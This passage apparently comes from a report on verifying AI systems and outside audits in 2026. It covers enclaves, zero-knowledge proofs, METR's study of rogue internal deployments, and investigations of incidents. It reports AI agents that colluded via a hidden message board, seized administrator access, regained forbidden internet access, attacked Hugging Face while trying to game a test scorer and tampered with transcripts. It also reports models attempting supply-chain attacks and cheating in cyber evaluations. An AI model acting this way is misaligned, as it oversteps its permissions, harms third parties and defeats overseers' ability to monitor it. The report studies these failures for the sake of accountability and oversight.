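An auditor therefore has to compare some records with the facts, for example by rerunning the tests they describe. This is slow, so the auditor takes a sample. If a share f of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

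1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If someone altered 1% of the records in a log of 100,000 before the developer committed to it, an auditor who checks 300 at random will find at least one altered record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks would work about as well on ten million records with 1% altered. If only 0.1% of the records are altered, 300 checks will find one 26% of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. If only one record in the 100,000 is altered, 300 checks will miss it 99.7% of the time.

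If the developer chooses the sample, it can pick 300 of the 99,000 unaltered records, and the chance of detection falls to zero. The developer can cheat almost as easily by drawing random samples in private. About 5% of them will contain no altered record, so it can redraw until it gets a clean one, which takes about 20 attempts on average.

To prevent this, the developer commits to everything before someone outside the company's control draws the sample. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training, selects the parts to verify after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments. In one version of Song's scheme, the provider's own committed data determine the sample, so a cheating provider could change an irrelevant detail and privately draw again. To allow for 2⁶⁴ such attempts, the scheme needs 315 samples even to catch a provider that falsifies half of the computation.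 A version in which an outsider supplies the random numbers needs 153, though it accepts a higher risk of error, about one in a million instead of one in a trillion.

Sampling can't detect records that are missing from the log. If the developer leaves out the 1,000 damaging records instead of altering them, the auditor can check all 99,000 that remain and find nothing wrong. To find the gap, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the records of chip-hours described in the previous section. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption. These give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing, so they leak few secrets. The developer's system can also send the auditor a hash when each test starts and another when it ends, so that the developer has to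 decide before it knows the result whether to hide the test.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its memory. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to run a test that hides the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer.

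The enclave first loads software that anyone can inspect. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies this software and includes a new encryption key. After each checks the attestation, the developer uses the key to send in the model, and the auditor uses it to send in the test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single overall result, signed and tied to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a customer can connect to an enclave that runs only a model whose hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with signed evidence of which model produced it, which also guards against another model being substituted.

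The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It produced fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Using a general-purpose processor instead of a GPU raised the cost to $2.61, and adding an enclave raised it to $5.80.

Newer GPUs have secure modes of their own. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an older chip that the slowdown is large for short inputs and small batches but shrinks as they grow. The slowdown should therefore be relatively small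 for an audit that runs thousands of long prompts together.

Model size is a bigger obstacle than speed. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current secure hardware is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes of memory.

The method also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which controls the signing keys, and enclaves give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks are a bigger concern in an audit than in most uses of secure hardware, because the company under suspicion may have the machine in its own building. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that people can choose which signature to trust. But each extra chip adds to the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave could expose the model.

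### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. It shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing anything else about the hidden inputs. For instance, the developer could prove that the model it committed to gave a certain answer to a certain question, while keeping all of the model's parameters secret.

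In simplified form, the developer writes every intermediate number of the calculation into an enormous table, along with equations the entries must satisfy, such as "this entry is the product of those two". It commits to the table, then encodes the equations as two polynomials that are identical only if every equation holds. The checker compares them at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if d is a million and the checker chooses among 2¹²⁴ points, a false calculation passes less than once in 10³¹ attempts. The developer also adds random numbers to disguise the few values that the checker sees.

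Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built a full audit this way in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The developer commits to its training data and finished model and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on either one, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. In one test, checking whether a set of 1,020 flower photographs contained anything resembling a rights-holder's pictures cost $108. The most expensive audit, which trained a film-recommendation model twice to see how changing the inputs would affect it, cost $8,456. The models were small, and the method reveals a model's architecture, though not its parameters. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues applied such proofs to benchmark scores, which customers otherwise have to take on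 trust.

Proofs for large language models existed in 2024 but were very slow, and they have become much faster since. The first two rows of the table come from Karvonen and colleagues, and the last two from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the parameters? |
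|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model | Yes |
| A compiler by Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2, 7 billion | About 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

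Claims about large models need careful reading. For example, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system for DeepSeek-V3 but reports timings for only some of the model's components.

FlashProve comes from Anthropic, which had publicly committed to developing a prototype of provable inference. It covers a much larger model than the others, Llama 4 Maverick, although that model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. By default, each proof checks a single token, the model's most likely next word after a given text. Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including the random choices the model makes between likely words. But each proof reveals a little about the model's parameters, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. Sable therefore suits auditors of open-weight models.

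Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. Song reports a factor of 71 to 93 for FlashProve, measured against the time a fast commercial system needs to read the same text. No company would accept that overhead for every answer, but an auditor needs proofs for only a sample. If the developer commits to all its answers and then proves a random one in 10,000, a factor of 50 adds only 0.5% to its computing bill.

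A harder problem is that these systems' proofs cover a slightly different model from the original. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof covers the model customers use only if the developer serves them the whole-number version.

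Song proposes checking random parts of the real calculation instead, with an allowance for rounding errors. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every response and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its main demonstration of a complete proof took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

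Proofs about training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs 130.6 seconds to prove a 512-token piece of training for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a trillion tokens one piece after another would take about 8,000 years, so an auditor of a frontier training run could check only a small sample.

### Repeating part of the work

If an auditor can run the model somewhere, a simpler option is to repeat some of the calculations and compare the results. Rounding complicates this too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even on a setting that should always select the most likely token.

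A model normally picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the checker use the same model, settings and seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in tests more than 98% of tokens matched. Where they differ, the checker compares the scores its own model gives the two choices. If its own choice scores 8.31 and the provider's scores 8.30, rounding explains the difference. A score of 5.2 for the provider's choice is too low for rounding to explain, and several such gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

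With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999). It adds no overhead for the provider, and the checker can process a finished answer several times faster than the provider generated it. The tests used open-weight models, including one with 30 billion parameters. On that model, a small change to the randomness setting was harder to detect when the provider and the checker used different chips.

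Other methods compare a model's internal activity rather than its output text. *TOPLOC* (2025) compresses a record of the model's activations more than a thousandfold, and the checker recomputes the activations from the text to see if they match. Karvonen and colleagues object that a match shows only that the named model processed the text, not that it generated the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the named model over it to produce a matching record.

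A checker can also avoid repeating the whole calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every activation in the network. The checker follows one random path from the output back to the input and confirms that each value on it follows from the values before it. This is much less work, but a single path can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

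Recomputation also works for training. The developer commits to its data, its settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks whether the result is close to the later one. If it isn't, the developer may have trained on something it did not disclose.

Recomputation requires the model and often the private prompts and seeds. An auditor of a closed model would have to repeat the work on a machine inside the company or in secure hardware, using the published hash to confirm that the model file is the right one. Recomputation protects secrets only when combined with another method, but it needs no special mathematics and can check the model in the form customers use.

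### A valid proof of the wrong thing

All of these methods establish that a stated test ran on a stated model, but none can establish that the test was a good one. Suppose a developer publishes a proof that its model refused all 500 dangerous requests in an agreed test. The proof is valid even if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or if the requests were too easy or covered the wrong danger. A cryptographic proof may even make a bad test more persuasive.

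The developer may also be running another model on other machines. A signature on every answer from the public product gives an auditor no information about an internal research model like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face. To rule out such a model, the auditor would have to account for all the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues think that proofs of training could at least put an upper limit on the size of any unaudited model that a given set of chips could have produced. A researcher at RAND, a policy research institute, has proposed making chips prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it, which could show that they have no room for a hidden model. Even this would cover only the data centres the auditor knows about.

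## What have outside reviews found, and did the developers act?

Outside reviewers have so far worked mostly by invitation and on the developer's terms. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute did the best-documented reviews of 2026, and one of METR's reviews concerned a real attack.

### One review of four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full chain of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored it, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. The study covered a fixed period, February 16 to March 16, so METR did not have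 to wait for a model release.

METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but did not have the means to make them survive serious efforts to find and stop them. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

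The companies could not veto the public report, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval. But METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. Readers of the report on four companies therefore could not tell whether a fifth had joined and then left after an embarrassing draft. Participants could also remove unpublished information, and METR marked a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

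METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. A careful reviewer might do that anyway, but METR says the need for good working relationships affected such decisions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which probably made it easier to get four rivals to take part. But this weakened the public report, because no company had a published finding of its own to answer. Outsiders also can't tell whether any company changed anything in response to its private report.

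### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are the company's own written arguments about how dangerous its models are. These reviews are narrower than the four-company study because each examines a specific claim by one company.

The first was a pilot in 2025, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received both the full and redacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public.

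Anthropic revised its next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR assessed versions from February 11 and March 3, 2026, and expected the public text to change to match the later one (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

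In May METR was much more critical. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this claim partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

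Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. If a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 say no and one doesn't answer, reporting 20 noes hides the fact that the last person might have said yes. Even 20 actual noes wouldn't settle much, because up to 14% of the researchers they represent could still disagree (at 95% confidence).

METR's objection to the reasoning matters more than the miscount. Anthropic's argument overlooked that a model might greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all of it, and that this acceleration could also contribute to a catastrophe.

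METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but by May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that had been on public sale for about three months, but it would not be for a model used only inside the company.

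METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after taking account of changes that Anthropic had prepared and METR expected to appear in the public version. METR had recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, along with other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning.

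Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on August 14. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", according to the post, but Anthropic was less confident in it than before because models had reached the top of its best tests. METR's account of the February report gives the automated research rating as "very low", so that rating may have risen too. METR's criticism may have contributed to the more cautious tone, but newer and stronger models could explain it just as well.

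Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in one of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. METR had not examined the classifier because its reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the new risk report but had not done so by mid-August (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on October 20 and one of its automated research section on November 5, about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had tested separately. Reviews on this schedule can improve the next risk report, but they come too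 late to affect releases in the meantime.

### How Hugging Face found the July attack

Hugging Face became a check on OpenAI without an invitation, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13, 2026.

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. When several of these warnings fitted together, its staff realised that someone had broken in. They had AI agents read the attacker's full action log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

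Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks. It was good enough, probably because reading a record of an attack is easier than carrying one out. The company ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left it.

It published its findings on July 16, reported the attack to law enforcement and began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the agents or who was running them.

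OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) describes several earlier warnings inside the company. On May 12, a week before METR published its study of the four developers, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store worked as a message board. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

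On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the store crashed because the agents were using it so heavily. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. Staff then repaired it and restarted cyber tests on July 7. The leaders handling the problem did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. A day later, agents had regained access to the internet.

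By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection three days later. A new alert on July 19 led its staff to files that the agents had left on an outside service, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. After its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

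OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for almost two months, but nobody with the power to stop the tests had judged it correctly. Hugging Face's disclosure did not set off the July 19 alert, and OpenAI might well have discovered the misbehaviour without it. But the two companies could identify the attacker quickly because each held half of the evidence. OpenAI would also have struggled to keep its part quiet, since Hugging Face had already gone public.

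On June 26, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, agents in an OpenAI evaluation took administrator control of the software store. The coincidence illustrates Apollo Research's point about the limits of testing only finished models.

### Six days inside OpenAI

When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement, it promised a review with outside advisers. On July 29 it named them as METR, Redwood Research and CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI establish what had happened on the computer networks. METR and Redwood looked at why the agents had behaved as they did, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) on August 26.

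Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, enough by Brundage and colleagues' estimate to pay for a whole audit at the lowest assurance level.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide their actions. One of the seven, whether the design of the test had contributed, was included at OpenAI's request. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether there had been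 similar incidents, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that saw the message board and did nothing wrong. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any contact with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

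The investigators then tested whether this larger set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The board let them check for missing records against a second source, although OpenAI had supplied both.

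The extra visits allowed METR to correct a mistake. During the first two visits, it thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third, it learned that the name belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work.

About 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The internal research model powered about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. METR also found that agents had tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the records were not entirely reliable.

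The question OpenAI added proved useful. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

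OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. METR says the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Many could already produce the string that counted as a correct answer, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it as well, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI also describes this mistake, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already had one and was trying to deceive the scorer.

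### AI analysts that the investigators did not trust

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 100 hours to read two million tokens, at about three-quarters of a word per token. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

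METR calls the analysts "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission.

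METR found no case in which Sol lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, far too much for three people to check in six days. METR still thinks the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without the analysts. Its counts of agents and messages seem fairly reliable because it could check them against other records. Its descriptions of the agents' motives deserve more caution because they depend more on which details Sol reported.

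A different company's model would have been a better choice, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest it would still have shared some of Sol's blind spots. It might also have refused the work, as hosted models did when Hugging Face asked them. METR's analysts also ran into OpenAI's cyber filters at first, but OpenAI switched the filters off for them.

OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR says the public version omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It also says it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators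 in, and that this influenced some of its drafting.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acted on the immediate danger before the outside investigators arrived. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked the test completely the next day. By July 25 it had ended all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. The investigators could not query the model because OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

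OpenAI announced its longer-term changes on August 26, the same day METR's report came out. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most serious alerts go to staff who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which might have changed the decision on June 27. In training, it is rewarding agents more often for recognising an impossible task and stopping. It also paused some training, which delayed research.

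These are substantial changes, and several address the causes that METR identified, but OpenAI's own investigation examined many of the same issues, and METR had no mandate to check the fixes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so it should do well on this case. It is harder to say whether it would catch a different kind of attack.

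### British tests of GPT-6 Astra

Government testers have been testing unreleased models for longer. UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That July, it found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

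AISI also had an incident of its own from July 25 to 28, when agents in its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It disclosed the incident and in October described the security changes it had made. Outside testing of dangerous models evidently carries some of the same risks as testing by their developers.

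On September 28, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of Astra, running without OpenAI's cyber filters, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

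OpenAI, by contrast, says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, reports a similar result from a simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

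Both results can be true. Suppose an agent meets an opportunity like the one in AISI's test once in every 1,000 tasks and takes it 29.2% of the time. That would produce about three attacks in 10,000 tasks, which would barely affect an average over ordinary work, but about 290 in a million tasks. The outside test was valuable because AISI looked closely at a dangerous situation that an overall rate can hide. Neither result shows how often customers' agents will face such situations, or how many attempts the filters on the released model would stop. METR thought similar filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions in July, but it did not test this.

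It is not clear whether AISI's findings changed Astra's release. OpenAI had already classed the model as Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and attributes that decision to its own investigation. It said it needed safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, and AISI's test is relevant to the second. OpenAI may have known the result early, since AISI had a pre-release version. But OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it began releasing the model, and AISI published its findings 25 days later. OpenAI amended the card on September 9 to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

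| Source of the finding | Finding | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers, May | Internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones | No change that outsiders can trace to the report |
| METR on Anthropic's automated research claims, May | The evidence was inadequate, though the conclusion was probably right | Anthropic prepared a revision, which METR still found inadequate |
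| Hugging Face, July | AI agents of unknown origin had broken into its systems | OpenAI identified its own agents four days later and shut down the main model |
| METR and Redwood Research, August | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them | OpenAI announced new monitoring and incident rules, which the investigators did not check |
| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra, September | Unsanctioned attacks were more frequent than with earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI had already begun the release; any effect on it is unclear |

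## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company and has access to its internal systems. The METR and Redwood investigators had some of this access at OpenAI, but only to study the July attack. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much broader access. By mid-November both companies had made agreements with outside groups, on very different terms.

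### The September pledges

On September 12, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei promised that evaluators inside Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and speak with staff. They would also have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", as quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match Anthropic and spoke of "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

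Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, however, that as late as October 5 both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which would probably make staff less frank. Another was to stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups have its experience.

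Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved a right of approval only for new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic had softened its position by October 8.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company finds a training method that halves the time it needs to build each new model. An evaluator can't explain why the risk is growing faster without mentioning the method, and a rival could save months of work by reading the explanation.

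### Two sets of terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

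METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the review. Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable, but it means an evaluator has to write something Anthropic will approve before it can publish freely.

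OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will test four claims about subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developer. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training.

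| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Duration | Unspecified | Four months | Unspecified | Six weeks | Unspecified |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | One training run; a second assessment is under discussion | OpenAI's alignment tests | Model internals during training |
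| Systems | About what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, agent records and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests and results | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; others only with OpenAI's knowledge | No interview rights announced | Approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
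| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto by Anthropic | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Nothing about internal-only models | General findings, though mainly for OpenAI's staff |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four, and thezvi quotes them at length. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

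In the invented case of the model that turned off its logging, an auditor would need only a few minutes with the right engineer to learn that there had been no server fault. Under Apollo's terms, the auditor would then have to find the server records or ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer had said. The rule protects readers from unconfirmed rumors, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of the finding and may let the company guess the source.

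### What Anthropic removed

On November 5, METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. According to the summary in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main conclusion is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

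METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

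For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the narrow one it described in October. The work began on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, so METR may have agreed to the terms earlier. A later report should show whether the narrower rule makes a difference.

Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion, which suggests that METR's right to publish is real. But Anthropic had little reason to fight this conclusion. The company had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and its leaders had been warning about the same trend. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own rules would be a harder test.

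Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Because most of the evidence is redacted, readers have little besides METR's reputation to help them judge whether its evaluation was biased, so its independence from Anthropic matters more.

### The case against OpenAI's terms

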